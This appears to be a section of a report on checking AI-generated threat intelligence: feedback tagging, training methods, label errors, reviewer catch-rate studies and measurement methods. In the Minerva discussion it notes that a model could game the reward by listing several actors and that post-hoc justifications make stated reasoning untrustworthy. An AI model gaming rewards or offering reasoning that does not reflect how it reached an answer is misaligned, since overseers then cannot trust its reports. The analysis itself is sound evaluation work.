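A confirmed error also makes a good test case. For claim (a), the team gives the model the passage with the commit ID and checks that it returns no file hash. Running all these tests whenever the team changes the model or prompt can reveal that a fix for one problem has brought back another. The team must keep test cases out of the prompt examples and training data. Otherwise the model may pass because it has seen the answer.

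Tags also let the team reset the confidence thresholds above which it releases outputs automatically. This takes longer, usually weeks, because each type of output needs a few hundred new tags. Those tags should come from a random sample, for reasons explained in the arithmetic below.

### Fine-tuning and preference training

Training the model itself is the slowest way to apply feedback. In supervised fine-tuning, the team gives the model source passages with correct answers and adjusts it until it tends to produce those answers. A "false" tag is little use for this unless the reviewer also supplies the correct answer.

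Preference training uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. For claim (b), the rejected answer is "Actor A did this" and the preferred answer is "Activity overlaps with Actor A". This method suits hedging well because the two answers are nearly identical except in the respect the reviewer cares about.

Fine-tuning on a company's own data has had mixed results. Microsoft fine-tuned GPT-4o on data that included articles its analysts had triaged in 2024, along with material for other security tasks. The fine-tuned model was more precise on indicators but less precise on techniques. It was also much worse at research, finding an average of 0.4 pages with new information per article, compared with 3.5 for plain GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model relied more on knowledge from its training. That is worrying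 for threat intelligence, because the newest facts are the least likely to be in a model's training data.

The security company CrowdStrike trains its AI agents on its analysts' work on a larger scale. It says the training uses every decision its managed-service analysts make about an alert, along with their reasons. The analysts also score the decisions of its triage system, Charlotte AI. CrowdStrike reports 98 per cent accuracy for that system, defining accuracy in a footnote as agreement with its own analysts.

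Agreement with analysts is a reasonable measure, but analysts can be wrong. If they were right 95 per cent of the time, a system that matched 98 per cent of their yes-or-no decisions could be right anywhere from 93 to 97 per cent of the time. CrowdStrike does not compare the system with and without the feedback. The system also sorts alerts, which is easier to label than attribution.

### Minerva: training without new human labels

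Many answers in threat intelligence have a catalogue number, so a program can check them. Alam, Piplai and colleagues (2026), in *Minerva*, used this to train models without asking analysts for new labels. They assembled 32,000 questions from public sources such as ATT&CK and the US National Vulnerability Database. Training works as follows:

1. The model writes eight answers to a question.
2. A program compares each answer with the catalogue and gives it a reward between 0 and 1. The exact technique number earns 1, and the right technique with the wrong sub-technique earns 0.5. For questions with several answers, the reward is the F1 score.
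3. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive results more likely and the others less likely.

If two of the eight answers are right and six are wrong, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, they all get zero and the model learns nothing. This happens often with hard questions. A model with a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt has a 66 per cent chance (0.95⁸) of failing all eight.

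Alam and colleagues therefore added a step for cases where none of the eight answers is fully right. The software usually shows the model the correct answer and prompts it to write a short justification. If the result passes several filters, the model trains on it as though it had answered the original question without help. This may improve the answers, but it also gives the model practice in justifying answers after the fact, which makes stated reasoning hard to trust.

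The method was tested on four small, fairly old models. Average scores on 12 benchmarks rose by 15.8 points over the original models, and by 4.3 points over the same training without the extra step. Most of the improvement was in tasks whose answer is a catalogue entry. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 17 to 48 per cent at identifying techniques in short attack scenarios. Its score barely changed on AnnoCTR, which involves extracting information from real reports.

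There is much less evidence on attribution. Only 779 of the training questions concern it, and none of the 12 benchmarks tests it. The attribution questions come from MITRE's descriptions of how each group operates, with the names removed, and any known alias counts as correct. Training with this reward cannot teach a model to write "overlaps with" instead of "is". Under the current formula, a model could even get full marks by listing several actors if one of them was right.

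Minerva still depends on human judgement, because people wrote the catalogues. It uses labels that experts have already checked and published, which are probably more reliable than a busy reviewer's tags. It makes sense for software to score technique numbers and for analysts to tag only confidence, evidence and campaign links.

### The effect of wrong tags

Every error a reviewer misses becomes a false label. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. A reviewer who accepts every right output but misses 30 per cent of the errors will tag 140 outputs as wrong and 860 as correct. Sixty of those 860 are wrong, so about 7 per cent of the "correct" labels are false.

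In general, if *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong and *m* is the reviewer's miss rate, the false share of the "correct" labels is

*em* / (1 − *e* + *em*)

The share of false "correct" labels grows quickly when the model is bad at its task, so the outputs that most need improvement produce the worst training data. If 650 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong, about the rate some tests find for ATT&CK techniques, the same reviewer tags 195 of the wrong ones correct, along with the 350 right ones. As a result, 36 per cent of the "correct" labels are false.

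Real reviewers also reject some correct outputs. In the first example, if they reject 5 per cent of the 800 correct outputs, the number tagged "false" grows by 40 to 180, and 22 per cent of those are correct.

Wrong labels also distort tests. In the earlier example, the reviewer missed 60 errors and made no wrongful rejections. A new model that repeats all 60 mistakes and agrees with every other tag would score 100 per cent against these labels, while a perfect model would score 94 per cent, so the team would choose the worse model.

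Thresholds become too lenient for the same reason. If reviewers find six errors among 300 high-confidence indicators, the error rate appears to be 2 per cent. But if they catch only 70 per cent of errors, the true number is probably closer to 8.6 (6 / 0.7), a rate of 2.9 per cent. The rate could be higher still, since errors that a model makes confidently may also be harder for people to spot.

A second analyst prevents only some of the false labels. With the miss correlation of 0.5 from the earlier example, two analysts would both miss 19.5 per cent of the 200 errors, leaving 39 false labels instead of 60. Double-tagging everything takes a lot of analyst time, so a team might do it only for test cases and a random sample of "correct" tags. If a recheck of 200 "correct" tags finds 14 errors, the team can estimate that about 7 per cent of these tags are false and decide whether they are good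 enough to train on. This estimate leaves out any errors that the recheck also misses.

### Selective labelling

A team that reviews only low-confidence outputs gets tags only for those. In the earlier threshold example, 60 of the 500 indicators were wrong, an error rate of 12 per cent. A reviewer saw 200 of the 500, and 54 of those were wrong, a rate of 27 per cent. Someone who looked only at the tags would therefore overestimate the model's error rate, and a model trained on them might start rejecting good indicators.

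Random checks of the released outputs correct this if the team weights the results properly. Suppose the team reviews 100 of the 300 released indicators and finds two errors. Each reviewed indicator represents three released ones, so the two errors count as six. Adding these to the 54 gives 60 errors in 500, or 12 per cent.

The feedback loop CrowdStrike describes could make the problem worse. As its AI handles the simple alerts, analysts spend more time reviewing and labeling difficult ones. That is a sensible use of experts, but the newest training data will contain fewer and fewer easy cases. If the AI then gets worse at those, the company will need another way to detect the decline.

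### Attributions that change years later

Some tags go out of date as analysts learn more. Unit 42 wrote about the Bookworm malware in 2015 but didn't finish linking it to Stately Taurus until 2025. An "actor unknown" tag would have been correct in 2015 but would be incomplete today.

If the team overwrites the old tag and trains the model only on the 2015 article with the 2025 answer, the model learns to name an actor from evidence that did not justify doing so at the time. The team should instead keep the old answer with the old evidence and add the new answer with the evidence that supports it. It should also date each tag and record what the reviewer had seen.

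The same record helps when a lucky guess turns out to be true. If someone later finds campaign C's malware in the incident behind claim (c), the claim changes from false to partial, because the link is true but was based on the wrong evidence. The rule that one shared address is not enough still holds.

Catalogues change too. Google replaced many of its group names in July 2026, so a program that looks for exact matches could mark a correct answer wrong for using the new name. Alam and colleagues tied some of their labels to snapshots from January 2026, and MITRE has published a new version of ATT&CK since then. A team can use lineage records to find the tags that depend on a changed name, technique or report, and relabel only those. Attributions and test cases are a sensible place to start, because old mistakes do the most harm there.

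### Malicious feedback

Anyone who can submit feedback can try to mislead the system. An attacker with access to a sharing community could mark real indicators as false positives until software removes them, or confirm a false attribution. A careless or resentful insider could do the same damage. MISP's report counts are a weak defence on their own because one user can submit many reports. Counting each organisation once is better, although an attacker may control more than one account.

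Permissions and approvals offer more protection. Microsoft's *Security Alert Triage Agent* uses analysts' feedback only if they explicitly provide it and someone approves it, and only for alerts about email and collaboration tools. According to Microsoft's *Phishing Triage Agent*, the permissions an analyst needs to teach a related system include the right to manage alerts. For threat intelligence, a second person could approve any tag that would remove a shared indicator or enter the training data. The team should also keep earlier versions of its lists, prompts and models so it can undo the effects of bad tags.

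### Testing an update on held-out data

Before a new prompt, rule or model goes live, the team should compare it with the old one on outputs that weren't used to create it. If indicators from one report end up in both the training data and the test data, the model may seem to generalise when it has only memorised that report. It is safer to put all reports on a campaign in the same set, and to train on older campaigns and test on newer ones.

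Suppose a team tests an update on 400 held-out outputs. The new version corrects 24 of the old version's errors and makes 10 new ones. If the update made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, so the improvement is probably real. The team should still read the 10 new errors. If several of them are false attributions and the 24 corrections are all to file hashes, the update has made the system more dangerous. Separate results for each output type would show this, and the team could release the new version for indicators only.

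A test set also becomes less reliable each time the team uses it to choose between versions, because the winner is partly the version that happens to suit those examples. Alam and colleagues, for example, disclose that 900 of the examples they used to select their final models also appear in five of their 12 benchmarks, and they provide a separate analysis without them. A security team can avoid the problem by keeping one set for everyday comparisons and another that it uses only before a release. It then has to replace the second set regularly with new reports and carefully checked tags.

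## Evidence on whether human review catches the errors

A team can test an update on held-out data to find out whether the new version makes fewer mistakes, but this doesn't measure how many of the remaining mistakes its analysts will catch. To measure that, someone has to know where the errors are before the review starts, which usually means planting them. Researchers have done this with nurses preparing medicines and people reading company reports, but nobody appears to have published such an experiment on AI-generated threat intelligence.

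The most direct evidence is the indicator study by Froudakis and colleagues, in which analysts who could see the tool's labels for domains were only about as precise as the tool. The rest comes from related security work, a near miss in military intelligence, other fields and surveys.

### Google's study of incident summaries

When a security team closes an investigation, an analyst usually writes a short summary for managers, auditors and lawyers. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, tested whether a model could write it. As in drafting threat intelligence, the model has to condense evidence without overstating it. The summary is easier to check, though, because all the evidence is in one case file and the reviewer does not have to judge outside sources.

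The study used 18 Google security analysts, 12 of whom had more than ten years' experience, and 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023. The incidents included ten each of cloud intrusions, coin mining, exposed credentials, malware and phishing. The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now several generations old.

In the first experiment, 15 analysts read case files and compared two summaries of each incident, one by the original analyst and one by the model. They chose the better summary and explained why. They preferred the human summary in 61 per cent of 211 comparisons. They cited factual problems in the AI summary in 42 per cent of comparisons and in the human summary in only 4 per cent. They said the AI summary was missing details in 35 per cent of comparisons, but that it was more complete in 41 per cent.

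Some of the factual errors would be hard to spot without the case file. One AI summary gave the incident's codename as the name of the malware. Another implied that security software had blocked some malware before it ran, when the first stage had already run. A third stated that a project's owner was working to improve security, which nobody had recorded. One analyst also mistook a summary written by a person for AI output and complained of "hallucinations" in it.

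The 42 per cent does not measure the share of errors the analysts caught, because they were explaining a preference and had no reason to list every error, and nobody had established how many errors there were. Each AI summary had about four readers on average. Comparing the errors each reader noticed would have given some idea of how many a single reader misses, but the paper does not include this comparison.

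In the second experiment, analysts edited 75 AI drafts until they were satisfied, then reported how much factual correction each draft had needed:

| Factual correction needed | Drafts |
|---|---|
| A great deal | 10 |
| Quite a bit | 10 |
| Somewhat | 13 |
| A little | 11 |
| None | 27 |
| No answer | 4 |

Forty-four of the 75 drafts (59 per cent) needed at least a little factual correction, so the analysts caught many errors. But Kramer and colleagues did not count the errors left after editing, and the analysts may have missed mistakes in some of the 27 drafts that supposedly needed no correction.

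Editing a draft took an average of 250 seconds, compared with 310 for writing a summary from scratch, but the difference could be due to chance. Participants may have spent most of that time reading the case file. Kramer and colleagues point out that analysts would normally already know the case. A second analyst checking an attribution often would not, so in this respect the experiment may be closer to threat intelligence than to the work it was meant to imitate.

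Finally, two other analysts compared each edited summary with the original human-written one, making 150 comparisons. They preferred the edited summary in 77 per cent of cases, rated the two about equal in 11 per cent, and preferred the original in 11 per cent.

This is good evidence that an analyst with an AI draft can write a useful summary, but much weaker evidence that the summary will be accurate. The edited summaries were about 30 per cent longer than the originals, so they may have won by including more detail, even if some still contained a factual error. The people who wrote the originals may also have been more rushed than those in the experiment. A comparison with the summaries that analysts wrote from scratch during the experiment would have been fairer.

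The analysts who edited the AI drafts were less enthusiastic than the two judges. Of the 13 who answered a survey, five thought that editing AI drafts gave better summaries, five thought that writing from scratch did, and three saw no difference. Kramer and colleagues suggest that the editors may have overestimated how common or serious factual errors were. Alternatively, the editors may have known of weaknesses that the judges didn't notice.

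One analyst raised a drawback that these figures don't measure. Writing a summary made the analyst step back from the details and check that the investigation had answered its original questions and followed up its leads. If a model writes the first draft, the team may lose that check without realising that writing had provided it.

### Cisco Talos's blind test

In May 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research arm, described a test in which reviewers did not know they were reading an AI draft. The draft was a report on a tabletop exercise, in which a client's staff talk through how they would handle an invented attack. A peer reviewer, a professional editor and a manager all praised it. The peer reviewer said it had far fewer typos and grammatical mistakes than the average report.

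The test covered one report and three reviewers, and the researchers planted no errors. They chose a kind of report that its author could check at a glance, since it mostly reorganises notes from the exercise. They contrast it with a forensic report, whose timestamps and file paths are hard to verify by hand. The result shows that the writing was good enough for Cisco's usual quality process, but it is almost no evidence of whether those reviewers would have caught a false hash.

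The fluency of AI drafts may be slightly worrying. Reviewers sometimes take typos and clumsy sentences as signs of carelessness and check the facts more closely, but a fluent AI draft can contain factual errors without those signs.

During testing, the Talos researchers found errors of substance, including recommendations that were irrelevant, repetitive or impossible to act on. When they edited several reports in one session, material from one report turned up in another, even after they had deleted the earlier notes. In threat intelligence, this could put one victim's indicators into another victim's report. A database lookup would confirm the indicators because they would be real and malicious. Only a search of the cited source would show that they didn't belong in the report.

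The researchers also tried using a model as a proofreader. It was good at finding misspellings, but it reported grammatical mistakes that did not exist and missed some that did, and its success rate was below 50 per cent. With the same model, prompt and draft, it caught a problem in one run and missed it in the next. The researchers judged it unsuitable for production use. They used models from around late 2025, and current ones may well be better, but a team that wants to use a model as an extra check should run it on the same draft several times before trusting it.

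### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated in the US military falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

According to the Hindustan Times account of their reporting, the error developed as follows:

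1. An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest that had come from US Special Operations Command Pacific.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.
4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked into the claim more closely and discovered the mistake.

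The analyst's own check evidently failed. The analyst either did not compare the chatbot's conclusion with the underlying intelligence or did so and missed the problem. It is unclear whether anyone else was supposed to approve the report. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that there is no public information on how the report was verified. It would therefore be wrong to cite the case as a failure of dual review, or as proof that dual review would have prevented it.

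Officials caught the error by examining the information behind the report, which a lineage requirement would have a reviewer do before release. By the time they caught it, the false claim was in a standard format, and readers may have assumed that someone had vetted it. The equivalent in threat intelligence would be a customer discovering that an attribution is false just before acting on it.

The account depends on anonymous sources. CNN cited four people familiar with the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One of them called the intelligence report "entirely false". Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* attributes to only two sources the claim that armed personnel were preparing to board. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or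 government product.

Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific commented. Three US senators later called for inspectors general to investigate, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* points out that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened.

Several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, and some officials said the technology was increasing the pressure to produce intelligence quickly. Both are plausible explanations for the mistake, but nobody has shown that either applied to this analyst. A single incident also cannot show how often human review catches errors. Nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports analysts corrected before sending them, or how many false ones officials never discovered.

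### An experiment with planted errors

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people through the crowdworking site Prolific to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Participants saw a table from a report and a value supposedly extracted from it by an AI, and judged whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on the same task, so they knew where the errors were.

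Everyone checked ten tables. The researchers made the first three values either all right or all wrong, to see whether early impressions mattered, and scored people only on the other seven, of which four were wrong. The results depended heavily on the kind of error:

| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A misspelt value, for example with two digits confused | 82% |
| A real value from the wrong year or emissions category | About 77% |
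| A value that broke one of the task's rules | 31% |

People missed most of the rule-based errors even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. One value was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21 per cent of people judged it correctly.

The same pattern would be a problem for threat intelligence, where many of the most serious mistakes are like the rule-based ones. To notice that "overlaps with" does not justify naming an actor, a reviewer has to understand the rule and apply it to an unfamiliar case. An indicator copied from the wrong victim's section is like a value from the wrong year, and an altered hash, which software can catch anyway, is like a misspelt value. Security analysts know their field better than crowdworkers know emissions accounting, so their catch rates may be higher, but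 the order of difficulty could easily be the same.

#### The effect of extra work

Beck and colleagues made half the participants type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the other half only had to mark it as wrong. People who had to supply a correction rejected fewer suggestions, including fewer of the wrong ones. They also rejected fewer correct values by mistake, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68 per cent compared with 66 per cent). In a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex and other differences, accuracy did not clearly differ between the groups.

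Overall accuracy is the wrong measure for a security team, because accepting a false attribution usually does much more harm than rejecting a true one. A rule that leads reviewers to reject fewer good claims but also catch fewer bad ones may leave the team worse off, even if it reduces the total number of mistakes.

Feedback tags can create this imbalance. If "correct" takes one click and "false" requires a reason code and a rewritten claim, a tired reviewer has a motive to choose "correct". *AI Decision Review Guidelines* has the same weakness, because the template makes explanations optional when the analyst agrees with the system. A team could let reviewers reject an output with one click and add the details later, or make approval take as much work as rejection, for example by having the reviewer mark the supporting passage.

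#### Attitudes, bonuses and first impressions

About 1,200 of the participants had answered a questionnaire on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate. They accepted fewer wrong values, though they also rejected more correct ones. The researchers could not assign people to be sceptical, so some other difference between participants might explain the result. Even so, a team choosing a second analyst for an important claim might prefer someone who doubts the model.

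People offered a bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth did no better than the others. Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start did not make people more careful later. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 seconds on right ones.

The catch rates come from very few tables, so they may partly reflect how difficult those tables were. More than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. Errors may be much rarer in ordinary security work, and a reviewer who has just approved fifty correct hashes may pay less attention to the next one.

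### What security staff report

The US training organisation SANS surveyed 536 cybersecurity and IT professionals for a report that the SANS Institute (2026) announced in July. Its author, Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, reports how often an AI security tool had led practitioners' teams in the wrong direction during the previous 12 months:

| Times misled | Share of respondents |
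|---|---|
| Never | 32% |
| 1 to 5 | 23% |
| 6 to 10 | 20% |
| 11 to 20 | 13% |
| More than 20 | 9% |

The few remaining respondents did not know or did not use AI. About two-thirds had therefore been misled at least once. But respondents could report only the mistakes that someone noticed, so a team that answered "never" may have an accurate tool or may check it badly, and a team that answered "more than 20" may be unusually good at finding errors.

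Most teams don't collect the figures that would show whether human review catches the errors. Respondents' most common measure of success is time and cost savings, used by 45 per cent. Only 37 per cent track precision and 25 per cent track recall. Bromiley points out that a team that watches only efficiency may not notice that its AI is missing real threats until one causes an incident.

Teams do use several methods to check their AI systems:

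- 52 per cent carry out periodic reviews.
- 49 per cent examine the AI's performance after an incident.
- 41 per cent run AI analysis in parallel with their traditional systems.
- 29 per cent compare results with industry benchmarks.

Running two systems in parallel can reveal omissions, because one may find what the other missed. Post-mortems also help, but they cover only cases where something has already gone wrong.

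Some teams may have written review procedures that they rarely follow. Senior security leaders answered a separate set of questions, and 50 per cent of them reported a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36 per cent of practitioners. In 39 per cent of organisations, staff use generative AI for security work informally, with no policy.

When asked which decisions they would trust an AI to make alone, 49 per cent of practitioners chose classifying threats and only 30 per cent chose confirming that a threat was real. The question did not cover attribution. These figures measure confidence, not accuracy, but the practitioners' caution is consistent with the worries about over-reliance that interviewees expressed in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*.

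Bromiley works for the security vendor Prophet Security and teaches for SANS. In the Help Net Security interview *The best defense against AI attacks*, Bromiley advises people to learn how a tool tends to fail and to check its output more carefully when an error would do more harm. Bromiley thinks training can cover typical failures, but that people learn how much to doubt a particular output only through practice, preferably where mistakes do little harm. Reviewing outputs with planted errors would give analysts that kind of practice and measure how many errors they catch.

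### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

A team can run its own small version of the missing experiment in four steps:

1. Collect mistakes that the model has really made, of each type that matters to the team.
2. Put similar mistakes into verified outputs. For example, change one character of a hash, turn "overlaps with" into "is", or add an ATT&CK technique that the source does not describe. Delete a few real indicators as well, to see whether reviewers notice omissions.
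3. Mix the altered outputs into the normal queue at a low rate. Analysts should know that the team plants errors, but not which outputs contain them.
4. Record each verdict, then have the software remove the altered output whether or not the reviewer caught the error.

The catch rate is the number of planted errors caught divided by the number planted. Suppose a team gets these results:

| Planted error | Planted | Caught | Catch rate |
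|---|---|---|---|
| Altered file hash | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Attribution without the source's hedge | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Both | 40 | 28 | 70% |

The combined figure of 70 per cent is misleading unless the model makes both kinds of mistake equally often. If four out of five real errors are missing hedges, reviewers will catch only about 58 per cent of all errors (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 90). The team should therefore report the two rates separately.

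Forty planted errors also give only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 70 per cent of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 82 per cent. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points takes more than 300 planted errors. A team that reviews 200 outputs a day, two of them with planted errors, would need about eight months to reach that number, although it would notice a very low catch rate much sooner.

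The results can also indicate how many real errors the reviewers missed. Suppose they catch half of the planted attributions and find 15 real overstated attributions in the same period. If they catch real and planted errors at the same rate, there were about 30 real ones, and the reviewers missed about 15.

This estimate is too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to catch than the real ones. Suppose reviewers catch 75 per cent of the planted attributions but only half of the real errors. From the 15 real errors found, the team would calculate a total of 20 and conclude that five got through, when 15 did. Planting copies of the model's past mistakes reduces this problem, but the team can copy only the mistakes somebody caught, and the ones nobody noticed are probably harder to catch.

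The team should measure wrongful rejections along with the catch rate, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but also rejects all the accurate intelligence.

The serious risk in planting errors is that a false attribution written for a test might reach a customer. The publishing software should keep a list of planted outputs and prevent their release. The team should also keep these outputs out of automatic blocklists and training data.

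### Sampling released outputs and the rule of three

Planted errors measure how well reviewers look, while the random checks of released outputs described earlier estimate how many errors remain afterwards.

A sample will often contain no errors, which does not mean that there are none. If a share *p* of released outputs is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen outputs are all correct is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

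The largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that would produce it 5 per cent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if a sample of 100 outputs contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If the team releases 1,000 outputs a month, as many as 30 errors could still be getting through each month. If the sample contains one error, the upper limit rises to about 4.7 per cent.

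The rule assumes that the rechecking analyst finds every error. If the analyst would catch only 70 per cent of errors, the limit becomes 3/(0.7 × 100), or about 4.3 per cent. The rule also assumes a random sample, so it does not apply if the analyst picks the outputs that are quickest to check.

For rare outputs, the rule gives only a loose upper bound. A team that rechecks all 20 of the attributions it published in a year and finds no errors can conclude only that its error rate for future attributions is probably below about 14 per cent. This is one reason to use planted errors when measuring attributions, since the team can create as many as it needs.

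A sample of hashes with no errors provides no evidence about attributions. If 95 of the 100 sampled outputs are hashes, the 3 per cent limit applies mainly to hashes, so each type of output needs its own sample.

### Estimating missed errors from two reviews

Without planting errors, teams that already use dual review can estimate how many errors reviewers missed by using a method called capture–recapture. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

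Suppose two analysts separately check the same batch of outputs. One finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, and eight errors are on both lists. The second analyst therefore found eight of the first analyst's 12, or two-thirds. If the second analyst also found two-thirds of all the errors in the batch, and that came to 10, there must be 15 errors in all. In general,

estimated total = (first analyst's errors × second analyst's errors) / shared errors

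which here is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Between them the analysts found 12 + 10 − 8, or 14, different errors, so they probably missed one.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the number of shared errors. With six instead of eight, the estimated total would be 20 and the analysts would have missed four. A team should therefore add up results from several batches before drawing conclusions.

#### The bias from correlated misses

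The method assumes that an error one analyst misses is no harder for the other to find. The two-analyst experiments in medicine suggest this is rarely true. When analysts tend to miss the same errors, their lists overlap more than the method assumes, so it underestimates the total number of errors.

The size of the bias follows from the earlier formula for two analysts. If each catches a share *c* of the errors and their misses have a correlation of *r*, the expected number of shared errors in a batch with *N* errors is *N*(*c*² + *rc*(1 − *c*)). Putting this into the capture–recapture formula gives an estimate of roughly

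*N* × *c* / (*c* + *r*(1 − *c*))

Suppose two analysts review 20 wrong attributions, each with a catch rate of 70 per cent, and the correlation between their catches is 0.5. On average, each finds 14 errors, and about 11.9 are on both lists. The estimated total is 14 × 14 / 11.9, or about 16.5. Together the analysts found 16.1 different errors, so the estimate suggests they missed fewer than one, when they actually missed 3.9.

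In the worst case, neither analyst can detect an error. If neither looks up hosting records, for example, they will both miss every false campaign link that depends on shared servers, and the estimate will be the same whether there are five such links or 50. A team should therefore treat the result as a minimum. A fresh review that uses different sources reduces the bias. An open review can't be used for this estimate because the second analyst has seen the first one's list.

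The estimate can also be too high. If one analyst concentrates on indicators and the other on attributions, they will find few of the same errors, even if both are excellent. If they found 12 and 10 errors, with only two in common, the estimated total would be 60. To avoid this, both analysts need to check the same outputs for the same kinds of error.

### Comparing two ways of reviewing

These methods measure a team's current performance, but not whether a checklist or a second analyst improves it. To find that out, the team needs to compare reviews with and without the change. It should choose at random which analysts use the new method first, then have the groups swap. Random selection is needed because volunteers may be keener or more experienced.

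Suppose one analyst catches 70 per cent of planted errors and the team hopes a checklist will raise this to 85 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement, the team needs about 120 planted errors in each group (with and without the checklist), or 240 in all. Twelve analysts could each review 20 of them, along with several hundred correct outputs. The total should be higher in practice, because verdicts from the same analyst tend to be similar and so provide less information than verdicts from different analysts.

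Few companies have enough attribution analysts for this, but several could share a set of altered reports through an industry group and pool the results. For each method, they should count the errors caught of each type, the correct outputs rejected, and the minutes spent. Adding a group that reviews the same sources with no AI draft would show whether the draft leads analysts into mistakes they would not otherwise make.
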